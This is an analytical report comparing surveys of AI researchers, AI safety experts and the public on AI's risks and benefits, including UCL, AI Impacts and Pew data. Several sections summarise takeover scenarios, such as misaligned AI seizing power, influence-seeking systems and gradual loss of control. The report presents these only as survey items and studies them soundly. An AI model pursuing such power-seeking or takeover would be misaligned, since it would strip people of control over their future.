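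A rough check suggests that a model without types would do well. On the four remaining items for each scale, scientists' average rating was 5.0 for benefits (standard deviation 1.0) and 4.8 for risks (standard deviation 1.1). Suppose that both sets of ratings follow bell curves, that they are unrelated to each other, and that anything above 4.5 counts as high. This imaginary population has no types, but it divides in much the same way as Bao's scientists:

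| | High on both | High benefit, low risk | Low benefit, high risk | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated bell curves | 42% | 27% | 19% | 12% |
| Bao's segments of scientists | 41% | 23% | 21% | 15% |

The match depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 4, 64% of the imaginary population would count as high on both risk and benefit. The 41% is therefore best read as the share of scientists in one corner of a two-dimensional spread of opinion, not as the size of a distinct group.

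### Why ambivalence matters

Among Bao's scientists, those who expected more harm from AI expected only slightly less good from it, so they don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Ratings of benefit accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in ratings of risk, which corresponds to a correlation of about −.09. The four risk ratings were more closely related to each other. Their reported reliability (a Cronbach's alpha of .77) implies an average correlation of about .46 between pairs. Knowing that a scientist worries about AI and inequality therefore helps to predict whether they worry about AI and civil liberties, but barely helps to predict whether they expect AI to improve people's health.

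Bao dropped the two items that overlapped with both scales, which probably weakened the link between risk and benefit a little. Response habits may also have hidden some of the link. Respondents rated how likely each effect was, so someone who chose high numbers throughout would look ambivalent, and someone who chose low numbers would look indifferent. Such habits would raise the correlation between risk and benefit, while a general liking or dislike of AI would lower it, and the two could roughly cancel out.

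Still, the ambivalent scientists' other answers suggest that most of them weren't simply giving high ratings to everything. On a scale from 1 to 5, they agreed about as much as the positive segment that regulating AI may slow important scientific progress (3.32 and 3.35, against 2.95 for the sceptics). But they were closer to the sceptics in expecting AI to have unintended consequences (4.43, against 4.58 for the sceptics and 3.89 for the positive segment). They were also less satisfied than the positive segment with existing rules for AI applications. Someone with these views accepts a main argument from each side of the supposed divide.

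The indifferent and ambivalent scientists gave quite different answers, though a single scale would place them alongside each other. When Bao asked how concerned they were that AI would worsen discrimination by income or social class, the indifferent averaged 2.44, almost the same as the positive segment, while the ambivalent averaged 3.43.

### Who belongs to which segment

Bao then tested which characteristics predicted membership of each segment, with the ambivalent segment as the baseline and the other characteristics held constant. The table gives the change in odds associated with a one-point step on each five-point scale, where the result met Bao's threshold of *p* < .01:

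| Characteristic | Odds of being sceptical, not ambivalent | Odds of being positive, not ambivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Social conservatism | 28% lower | no clear difference |
| Economic conservatism | 25% lower | no clear difference |
| Deference to scientific authority | 25% lower | 27% higher |
| Belief that science is the best source of knowledge | 34% lower | no clear difference |
| Attention to political news | no clear difference | 25% lower |

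Bao measured deference with a single statement, "scientists know best what is good for the public", because scientists' answers to the usual three statements were not consistent with one another.

Bao predicted that political moderates would be more likely to be ambivalent, and concluded that extreme values go with one-sided attitudes. The results support this only for the sceptics, who were the most liberal segment. Scientists in the positive segment weren't clearly more conservative than the ambivalent ones after Bao controlled for other characteristics. The sample leaned left, so it provides little evidence about strong conservatives.

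The odds of being indifferent rather than ambivalent were 2.4 times as high for life scientists as for computer scientists, but social and physical scientists did not differ clearly from computer scientists. Scientists who had collaborated across more disciplines rated the risks slightly lower, whereas Bao had expected them to see both more risk and more benefit.

These characteristics, together with age and gender, explained about 10% of the variance in perceived risk and 12% in perceived benefit. If AI scientists' views were divided along political or disciplinary lines, their politics and field should predict those views much better.

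### Surveys since ChatGPT

Bao's survey closed months before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which brought AI to a much wider public and could have changed opinion in both groups. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and a sample of US adults in 2024. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues report that 76% of the experts thought AI would benefit them personally and 15% thought it would harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm, and a third were unsure. 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years.

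The gap over benefits that Bao found is therefore still there, and it looks wide. But a question that makes people choose between benefit and harm can't detect ambivalence, because a scientist who expects a lot of both has to pick one or say they are unsure.

In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) measured perceived risk and benefit separately. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 scenarios for the next ten years, ranging from AI that "creates many jobs" to AI that "considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 scenarios on how likely, risky and useful they were, and how positive or negative they were overall. Experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky, more useful and more positive than the public did.

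Brauner and colleagues also estimated how much risk and benefit each contributed to the overall judgment. Risk counted half as much as benefit for the public and a third as much for experts, so one extra point of benefit would offset two extra points of risk for a typical member of the public and three for a typical expert.

If Bao's scientists weigh risk and benefit in a similar way, those who rate both equally high would favour AI overall. An expert who expects to benefit from AI may still be very worried about it, which could explain how 76% of Pew's experts expected to benefit even though about half of Bao's scientists belonged to segments that see high risk.

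Brauner and colleagues found that experts saw less risk than the public, whereas Bao found that the two groups saw similar levels. The wording of the questions may explain some of this difference, because Brauner and colleagues analysed how risky people thought each scenario was *for them personally*, while Bao asked about harms to society. AI researchers may reasonably think they are safer than most people from a technology that displaces workers.

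The US public seems to have remained ambivalent about AI since ChatGPT arrived. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, reported in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), 69.5% expected AI to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so at least 21% expected both. No comparable recent figure seems to exist for AI scientists.

### Do experts distinguish between risks more than the public?

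Bao thought that scientists' views of particular effects were more nuanced than the public's. Sceptical scientists still gave AI a middling chance of strengthening the economy and improving health, and scientists in the positive segment gave it a middling chance of displacing workers. Each segment of the public tended to rate all the benefits alike and all the risks alike. *What governs attitudes towards AI*, which compared 425 technology workers with 3,524 US adults, also concluded that experts hold more nuanced views.

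The averages in Bao's table support this for benefits. Scientists' ratings of the five benefits span 1.3 points, from 4.0 to 5.3, while the public's span only half a point. Pew similarly found that experts were optimistic about jobs but, like the public, sceptical about AI's role in news and elections.

The evidence for risks is much weaker. Scientists' average ratings of the five risks span 1.4 points and the public's span 1.0, but that difference comes entirely from the item on what it means to be human. Without it, the ranges are 0.7 for scientists and 0.8 for the public. However, averages can hide distinctions that individuals make in opposite directions, so a proper test would compare how strongly individuals' risk ratings correlate in each group.

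Brauner and colleagues' data contain one hint that experts don't separate risks very finely. They also asked how harmful each scenario would be to society, but dropped the question because both experts' and the public's answers tracked personal risk so closely. Comparing the groups scenario by scenario is harder. The 119 experts rated 15 scenarios each, so each scenario got only about 25 expert ratings, against about 235 from the public. Averages of 25 ratings vary more by chance than averages of 235, which would make experts appear to draw finer distinctions even if they didn't.

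Members of the public can also name quite different dangers when they answer in their own words. Pew Research Center (2025) asked Americans who rated AI's risks as high to give their main reason. Of these, 18% cited the damage AI could do to accurate information, and 17% doubted people's ability to control AI.

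## What 4,260 AI researchers say worries them most

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) let AI researchers describe AI's dangers in their own words, as Pew did with the public. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% of those who answered mentioned existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use, at 10.6%.

To find respondents, the team listed 165,226 people who had written AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024, then emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI. They worked in 92 countries, although the survey was only in English.

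O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number of people who started the survey (7,595). Only 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed responses from 4,260 people, about 4% of those it had emailed. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which defends a rival series of surveys of machine learning authors, uses the 4% figure and criticises the team for reporting no efforts to reduce or measure non-response bias. The team does acknowledge that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be perfectly representative.

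### Sorting the answers by hand

Of the respondents, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question about their main worry. The team tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful, and sorted the answers by hand instead. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 codes, or labels for kinds of worry. After discussion the team settled on 51, including labels for irrelevant and unclassifiable answers, and gave each answer up to three. These five codes bear most directly on misuse, misalignment and power concentration:

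| Code | Share of answers | The team's description |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional use for harm by members of the public or criminals |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use of AI |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Ensuring AI aligns with human values/control |
| Power concentration | 3.9% | Control of AI by a few dominant actors |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Fear that advanced AI could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm |

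The team's "misuse" category covers people who use AI badly without meaning any harm, so it differs from misuse risk as this report defines it. But the boundary is unclear, because the team's own example of a "misuse" answer, that AI "can be misused in the wrong hands", sounds a lot like malicious use. Ananya Karanam, the main coder, explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few respondents described specific uses, so their answers often didn't show what the user intended. Karanam also acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the codes. The paper doesn't report how often a second coder would have chosen the same ones.

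The "existential risk" code has a different problem, because it describes an outcome without specifying a cause. A researcher who fears an AI-designed pandemic could belong under both existential risk and malicious use.

### How the grouping changes the totals

With 51 codes, most categories will look small. Misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) are the next largest after malicious use and misuse, and no other code exceeds 5.4%. Adding related codes together changes the picture considerably:

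| Category | One code | With one related code | With several more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk | 10.6% (malicious use) | up to 20.5% (adding misuse) | up to 32.1% (adding misinformation, manipulation and fraud) |
| Misalignment risk | 4.0% (alignment and control) | up to 7.4% (adding existential risk) | up to 12.0% (adding advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment) |
| Power concentration risk | 3.9% (power concentration) | up to 6.0% (adding tech companies) | up to 13.0% (adding profit motives and inequality) |

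These totals are upper limits because one answer can have several codes. The true share for each group lies between the share for its most common code and the total. The shares for all the codes the paper lists add up to about 137%, so at least 18% of answers must have received more than one code.

O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers were coded as malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The separate percentages for these four codes add up to 26.8%, so few answers received more than one of them. The overlap could be much larger between alignment and existential risk, since the team's example of an existential worry, "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction", also seems to describe an alignment failure.

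Misuse is the largest concern in every column of the table, which is some evidence that this result doesn't depend on one particular choice of codes. The order of misalignment and power concentration is much less certain. They are nearly tied on single codes, and power concentration is slightly ahead in the broadest grouping. Comparing malicious use alone with the broadest versions of the other two would, however, put misuse last.

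### What a single worry leaves out

Most answers don't mention the worries that the respondent rejects. Two researchers who write about engineered pandemics would get the same code even if one also fears rogue AI and the other thinks it is science fiction. An exception is the respondent who wrote "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself" and blamed the people who deploy much simpler systems, as a member of a misuse camp would.

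The shares therefore can't show which worries occur together in the same person. Answers with two or three codes don't help much, because they mostly reflect how much someone wrote when asked for one worry.

The same survey let respondents tick any number of harms from a list, and their worries overlapped a great deal. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 77% ticked misinformation, 65% the use of personal data without consent, and 59% an increase in cybercrime. At least 42% must therefore have ticked both misinformation and data use, and at least 36% both misinformation and cybercrime. In the written answers, though, only 8.8% gave misinformation as their main worry.

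That ratio can't be applied to existential risk, because people may be more inclined either to put it first or to dismiss it entirely. But it shows that a worry can be very widespread among researchers and still make up a small share of the answers to this question.

Other surveys that offered fixed options produced larger shares for the same risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three risks out of 24 that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of them, and the centralisation of power came second with 23.5%. Picking at random would give each risk 12.5%, so even the top two were picked only about twice as often as expected by chance.

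Broad categories raise the shares further. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers to choose the biggest risk over the next ten years. Human misuse was chosen by 37.9%, structural effects such as the concentration of power and economic disruption by 28.2%, and misalignment by 20.4%. The misalignment share is five times the share that the UCL team coded under alignment and control. Researchers may have become more worried about misalignment in the two years between the surveys, but listing it as one of a few broad options could easily account for much of the difference. With 103 respondents, the misalignment figure also has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

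### Researchers who think AGI is inevitable

O'Donovan and colleagues compared the worries of different groups of researchers. Some of the differences were modest. Women named bias more often than men (8% vs. 4%), and people in companies named hype more often than people in universities (7% vs. 4%).

Beliefs about AGI made a bigger difference. 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry, though few did (5%, against 1% of those who disagreed). They were also less likely to name hype (2% against 10%). These gaps are about five and nine standard errors, much larger than chance would normally produce.

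The limit of one answer per person doesn't explain the gap in existential worry either. Sceptics who named hype couldn't also name extinction, but if hype's share rose by eight percentage points and the other worries shrank in proportion, existential worry would fall only from 5% to about 4.6%.

The undecided quarter seem to fall between the two groups. If the people who wrote answers resembled the whole sample, the undecided must have named hype about 7% of the time for the overall figure to reach 5.1%. This would fit a gradual shift in worries with belief in AGI, but it isn't strong evidence against separate camps, because an undecided group drawn from both camps would also average in the middle.

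Researchers who think AGI is inevitable were also more likely to see more benefits than risks in AI, and much more likely to agree that it should be developed as quickly as possible. In the whole sample, 29% agreed with that statement and about 40% disagreed, Tech Brew reports.

Researchers who believed in AGI were more likely than sceptics both to name existential risk and to favour fast AI development. This fits poorly with the idea that researchers differ along a single axis from cautious to eager, because on that axis the people who name existential risk more often should also want AI to develop more slowly.

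A better account needs at least two questions: how powerful AI will become, and whether that will turn out well. Someone who expects AGI has more to hope for and fear than someone who thinks AI is oversold. They may also want it developed quickly if they expect to control it. Field found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) that people who wanted AGI sooner tended to see AI as a tool.

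However, the believers who named existential risk and the believers who wanted speed may be different people. Only about 95 researchers, five per cent of the believers who wrote an answer, named existential risk, and they could all want to slow down while many of the others want to press ahead. In that case, people who think AGI inevitable would be common at both the cautious and the eager end, with sceptics in between, and the single axis could still fit. The UCL team could check this by comparing the answers those 95 or so gave on speed with the other believers' answers.

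The meaning of "inevitable" is also unclear. The team didn't define AGI or ask when it would arrive, so those who consider it inevitable could include people who expect it in three years and others who expect it in two hundred.

### Is AI a normal technology to researchers?

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to view AI as "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. They take the phrase from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI should be understood as a tool, like earlier transformative technologies. The UCL team cites as evidence the many answers about how people use AI once it leaves the laboratory. Hype (5.1%) was also a more common main worry than existential risk.

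The survey's other answers weaken the case that researchers regard AI as just another technology. Twice as many agreed as disagreed that AGI is inevitable, which seems to conflict with that view, though it is difficult to say how much without a definition of AGI. Karanam says the 3% figure for existential risk "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

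Naming some other worry doesn't imply a low estimate of catastrophe. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, because misinformation is already happening and extinction probably won't. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers commonly seem to express more concern about other issues, yet the median researcher in its surveys has consistently given at least a 5% chance to extinction or something similarly bad. In December 2024, five months after the UCL survey closed, the median was 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking such questions treats researchers as forecasters and hides their uncertainty. The two projects also recruited different samples, so their results can't be combined as though the same people had answered both.

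The 3.4% is good evidence that extinction isn't at the front of most AI researchers' minds, but not that they think it unlikely. People often worry more about likely and familiar harms than about remote disasters that would be far worse, and a researcher may also name the problem that seems most neglected or easiest to do something about. A defender of the UCL reading could reply that a 10% chance of extinction ought to dominate anyone's worries, so people who write about misinformation instead can't really believe their own number. This objection has some merit, since a probability typed into a survey may not reflect much thought. Even so, when Karanam asks in the article's title whether researchers are concerned about the existential threat and answers "Our survey suggests not", that goes further than the survey question allows.

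## The AI Impacts surveys of machine learning authors

The median estimates that AI Impacts sets against the UCL result come from its own Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers in four waves:

| Year of survey | People analysed | Publication venues | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2 | above 15% | 2061 |
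| 2022 | 738 | 2 | 17% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 6 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 6 | 10% | 2042 |

HLMI stands for high-level machine intelligence, which means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

The 2023 wave has the fullest published data. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes it, and a 2025 journal version with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) adds the 2022 wave. The researchers looked for the email address of everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues, including the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, and found 20,066, of which 18,459 worked. In the invitation, they described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Respondents received $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes.

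For the fourth wave, Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the relevant venues. The results came out in September 2026 but describe opinion in December 2024. The 2023 wave was larger, so AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is wrong to call this the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time.

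### Five outcomes that add up to 100%

In 2023, every respondent was asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity: extremely good (such as rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (such as human extinction).

Someone might give five outcomes, ordered from best to worst, probabilities of 20%, 35%, 20%, 15% and 10%. That person is a net optimist, because good outcomes get 55% and bad ones 25%, but still sees a 10% chance of something like extinction.

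Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents put some probability on both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Net optimists made up 68% of the sample, and 48% of them gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among net pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Overall, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Net optimists made up 57% of that group (0.683 × 0.484 ÷ 0.578), so most researchers who see a real chance of catastrophe think a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. Still, net optimists were less likely than other respondents to give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance (48% compared with about 78%).

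Unlike the ambivalence in Bao's survey, a mixed answer here expresses uncertainty, because only one of the five outcomes can come true.

Uncertain people can still form camps. Half of all researchers could give catastrophe about 1%, for example, and the other half about 20%. The published shares show little sign of such a gap:

| Chance given to extremely bad outcomes | Share of respondents, 2023 |
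|---|---|
| Under 5% | 42% |
| 5% to just under 10% | 20% |
| 10% to just under 25% | 28% |
| 25% or more | 10% |

Nearly half of respondents are in the two middle rows, where a gap should appear if respondents were split into dismissive and alarmed groups. The rows are wide, though, so there could be a smaller gap within them.

Grace and colleagues chart 800 individual answers, which run from extreme optimism to extreme pessimism. Some people see AI as a gamble between flourishing and extinction, and put nearly all their probability on the two extremes. There can't be many of them, because any who put at least a quarter on the bad extreme are among the 10% in the last row. AI Impacts also says that few respondents are confident optimists or pessimists, and that high hopes and dire concerns usually go together.

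Each person's answers must add up to 100%, so a point given to one outcome can't go to another. If people divided 100% among five outcomes at random, favouring none, the shares for any two outcomes would correlate at −1/4. A correlation of that size between the shares for a good outcome and a bad one would therefore be no evidence of rival camps.

### How the wording changes estimates of extinction

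Respondents also got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table sets the answers beside those for extremely bad outcomes in the five-way question:

| What respondents estimated, 2023 | People | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
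| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The long-run effect of HLMI is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction caused by AI advances in general, because the first is a case of the second. Yet researchers who were asked about loss of control gave higher estimates. The gap in 2023 is about 2.7 standard errors, and the 2022 survey had the same pattern (a mean of 20.5%, against 15.7%). Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine, or perhaps some people estimated how likely extinction would be *if* humans lost control. In either case, the question is a poor measure of misalignment risk. Nobody saw more than one of the three versions, so the answers also can't show which individuals think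 loss of control is the main danger.

The five-way question had the opposite effect. Its mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, while the three direct questions together averaged about 17% among largely the same people. The 9% should have been at least as high, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment and the question assumed that HLMI would exist. Seeing four other outcomes probably reminded respondents of other ways things could go. Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for the medians but less so for the means.

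It is also unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. AI Impacts acknowledges that extinction may account for only a small part of these probabilities, since some respondents described other catastrophes in their written comments.

### What the gap between median and mean can show

The mean is well above the median in every row because a minority gave very high estimates. On the general question, the lower half of respondents gave 5% or less and contributed at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%, so the upper half must have averaged at least 27%.

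These summary figures aren't enough to tell whether respondents form two groups, one near zero and the other near 30%, or are spread along one smooth curve. A beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0% and 100%) can produce much the same figures. With the reported mean and standard deviation, it has a single peak, at zero, and a median of 4.6%. It fits less well at higher values, with 39% of people giving at least 10%, compared with the 47% reported, although some of those who answered 10% may have been rounding up. A mixture of two groups could fit as well or better.

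By December 2024 the median on the general question had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. The doubling overstates the change because people favour round numbers. In 2023, 47% had already answered 10% or more, so a small shift in answers from 5% to 10% was enough to double the median. For the three extinction questions combined, the share giving at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51%. In 2024, 26% gave at least 25%.

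### Concern about named scenarios

In 2023, 1,345 respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The table groups the scenarios that bear on misuse, power concentration and misalignment, and gives the share of respondents who thought each deserved substantial or extreme concern:

| Risk | Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
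| Misuse | AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Misuse | Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Power concentration | Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% | 69–72% |
| Power concentration | AI worsens inequality by benefiting some people disproportionately | 71% | 69–72% |
| Power concentration | Near-full automation leaves most people economically powerless | 47% | no figure |
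| Misalignment | A powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe | over 30% | 43–46% |
| Misalignment | AIs with the wrong goals gain power and reduce the human role in decisions | over 30% | 43–46% |

The grouping is debatable, since AI systems could manipulate opinion without anyone intending harm. Misuse comes first, as in the UCL survey, but misalignment looks far less like a fringe concern. In 2024, over 40% of respondents thought each misalignment scenario deserved serious concern, whereas only 4% of respondents to the UCL survey named alignment and control when asked for one main worry. The ratings don't show why people are concerned. As Grace and colleagues point out, a scenario can seem concerning because it is likely, disastrous or both.

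The groups concerned about different risks overlap a lot. In 2024, 83% were seriously concerned about false information and 46% about one of the misalignment scenarios, so at least 29% were concerned about both, or more than 60% of those concerned about the misalignment scenario. In 2023, at least 46% were concerned about both dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers.

These minimums rule out a clean split between respondents who worry about AI itself and those who worry about how people use it. They don't show whether respondents with one worry are more likely to have the other. If worries about misalignment and false information were unrelated, about 38% of respondents would have both, but the true figure could be anywhere from 29% to 46%.

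Grace and colleagues have published the anonymised individual answers from 2022 and 2023, and AI Impacts released open-source code with a reanalysis of the 2023 survey in December 2024. A researcher could use the data to calculate how the eleven ratings correlate and test whether types fit them better than a continuum. The sample is more than four times the 300 people that taxometric analysis requires.

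Respondents gave mixed answers to other questions about misalignment. Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI would do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Of those asked, 54% thought this was a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

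Respondents were also unsure whether AI systems would seek power, the part of the argument closest to instrumental convergence. Of eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, taking actions to attain power was the only one with a median answer below an even chance.

Most respondents held moderate views on the pace of AI progress. When asked in 2023 what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 5% chose much slower, 30% somewhat slower, 27% the current speed, 23% somewhat faster and 16% much faster. About 80% therefore chose the current speed or one step either side of it, whereas polarisation between accelerating and stopping would have concentrated answers at the extremes. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 34% favoured slower progress and 34% faster, although support for much slower progress had risen to 9%.

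### Are researchers who have thought more about AI more worried?

Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI's risks gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability, though the difference seems modest. AI Impacts says that respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave answers similar to everyone else's but somewhat higher. Those who had thought about the subject a little or very little gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, the same as the whole sample.

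Groups with the same median can still disagree. Many researchers answer exactly 5%, and a group's median will stay at 5% as long as more than half give at least 5% and fewer than half give 10% or more. Two groups could both have a median of 5% even if 35% of one and 49% of the other gave at least 10%.

The direction matches Field's weak correlation between familiarity with safety concepts and concern, and it is equally unclear which causes which.

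In 2023, 55% of respondents said that concerns about future AI risks are due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, while 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. A different random subset answered each question, but both subsets represent the same population, so at least roughly a quarter of researchers must hold both views. They apparently think that the public worries for the wrong reasons but that the risks still deserve more work.

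### Framing and forecasting skill

Critics of the survey object that its answers depend too much on how AI Impacts frames the questions. The clearest example is the forecasts of AI's arrival. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116. In 2024 the gap was still 56 years. Answers also varied with the question format. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years when the survey fixed the probability and asked for a date, compared with 34 years when it fixed the dates and asked for probabilities.

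Estimates of the probability of extinction may depend even more on how the question is asked. AI Impacts discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave estimates nearly six orders of magnitude lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X".

AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant 0.0001% would enter 0 or 1, not 5, and that the many answers of 10% or 50% can't all be failed attempts to express tiny probabilities. It adds that, to its knowledge, only one study has found that examples of rare events have so large an effect. Those who had thought longest about AI risk also don't give lower estimates than everyone else, as they should if such examples regularly brought people down to tiny probabilities.

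The reply is convincing for the high estimates, but it doesn't show that someone who answers 5% has a settled belief. Unstable answers would blur any gap between camps, so a smooth spread of estimates is weaker evidence for a continuum than it seems.

Critics, including O'Donovan and colleagues, also object that AI researchers aren't forecasters. Grace and colleagues accept that their respondents have no special forecasting skill, and that most of the answers can't be close to the truth because they differ so widely. AI Impacts defends the project by saying that the survey disproves the claim that nobody in AI worries about extinction, and that policy always rests on someone's guesses about the future. Respondents' lack of skill would be a serious problem for anyone using the survey to predict what AI will do, but it matters much less for learning what researchers believe.

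### The sponsor and the people who didn't answer

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on AI risk, paid for the survey. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please them because money for this kind of work is easy to find. It also points out that it spends much of the budget on paying respondents, which reduces the bias that a dishonest surveyor would want. These points are better evidence against deliberate slanting than against unconscious bias in the wording. The public data and the stability of the questions since 2016 are a stronger defence, as outsiders can check both.

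The survey's affiliations could also have attracted sympathetic researchers. In 2022 Grace varied the logos on the invitations and left some invitations without any. The logos were those of Oxford, AI Impacts and two institutes known for work on AI risk. She saw no systematic difference in response rates, but notes that this was not a careful experiment.

The bigger question is whether the 85% who didn't respond in 2023 would have answered differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Critics of AI Impacts suspect instead that worried people are more willing to take part.

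AI Impacts concedes that AI safety researchers were probably keener to take the survey. But only 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so safety researchers were at most about a tenth of the sample. The invitation didn't mention risk. Of the people who answered any question, 95% reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions about extinction.

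Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 nonrespondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Most of the characteristics they checked had no significant link to beliefs about when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out, although women expected less extreme outcomes in both directions.

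The Harvard audience, which had chosen its topic, gave far higher estimates when answering a question that Kestin and Soares adapted from this survey. Part of the gap comes from the later date and changes to the question, but the gap still suggests that people who already feared AI don't dominate AI Impacts' sample.

Still, the median for everyone contacted could be below 5% without any massive nonresponse bias. In 2023, 58% of respondents put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more. If fewer than 49% of the people who didn't respond would have done the same, the overall median would be below 5%. In a separate 2019 survey, cited by Grace and colleagues, 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2%. A change in opinion doesn't easily explain the lower figure, because AI Impacts found a median of 5% in both 2016 and 2022. Until 2023, at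 least, the typical researcher's estimate is better described as a few per cent than as exactly 5%.

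## Which catastrophe scenarios AI safety researchers expect

AI Impacts asked published machine learning researchers how likely a catastrophe is, but most of the answers don't specify a cause. People who work on AI risk have usually thought harder about causes. If they form camps based on which cause they expect, one group should expect AI systems to seize control and another should expect people to cause the catastrophe, with few researchers in between.

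The most direct evidence comes from Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. They received 75 responses, a rate of 56%. Respondents had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, then say how probable each of these explanations was:

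| Scenario | What happens | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world | 16% |
| Influence-seeking systems | Developers accidentally train many AIs to seek influence, and humans end up extinct or permanently powerless | 16% |
| Gradual loss of control | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future | 18% |
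| War | Humans fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI | 15–18% |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI in a way that causes the catastrophe, outside such a war | 15–18% |
| Other | Anything else | 25% |

The medians for the five named scenarios were also close together, between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other" was 20%. The means add up to more than 100%, probably because Clarke and colleagues told respondents to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

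The first three scenarios are all forms of misalignment, and the median respondent gave them a combined probability of 50%. The wider field seems to have different priorities. The AI researchers whose answers Karanam coded named malicious use more often than alignment and control, though they were describing worries and not explaining a catastrophe. Among the safety researchers, 69% said they gave the superintelligence scenario a lower probability than when they entered the field, perhaps because they had come to think that something else would happen first.

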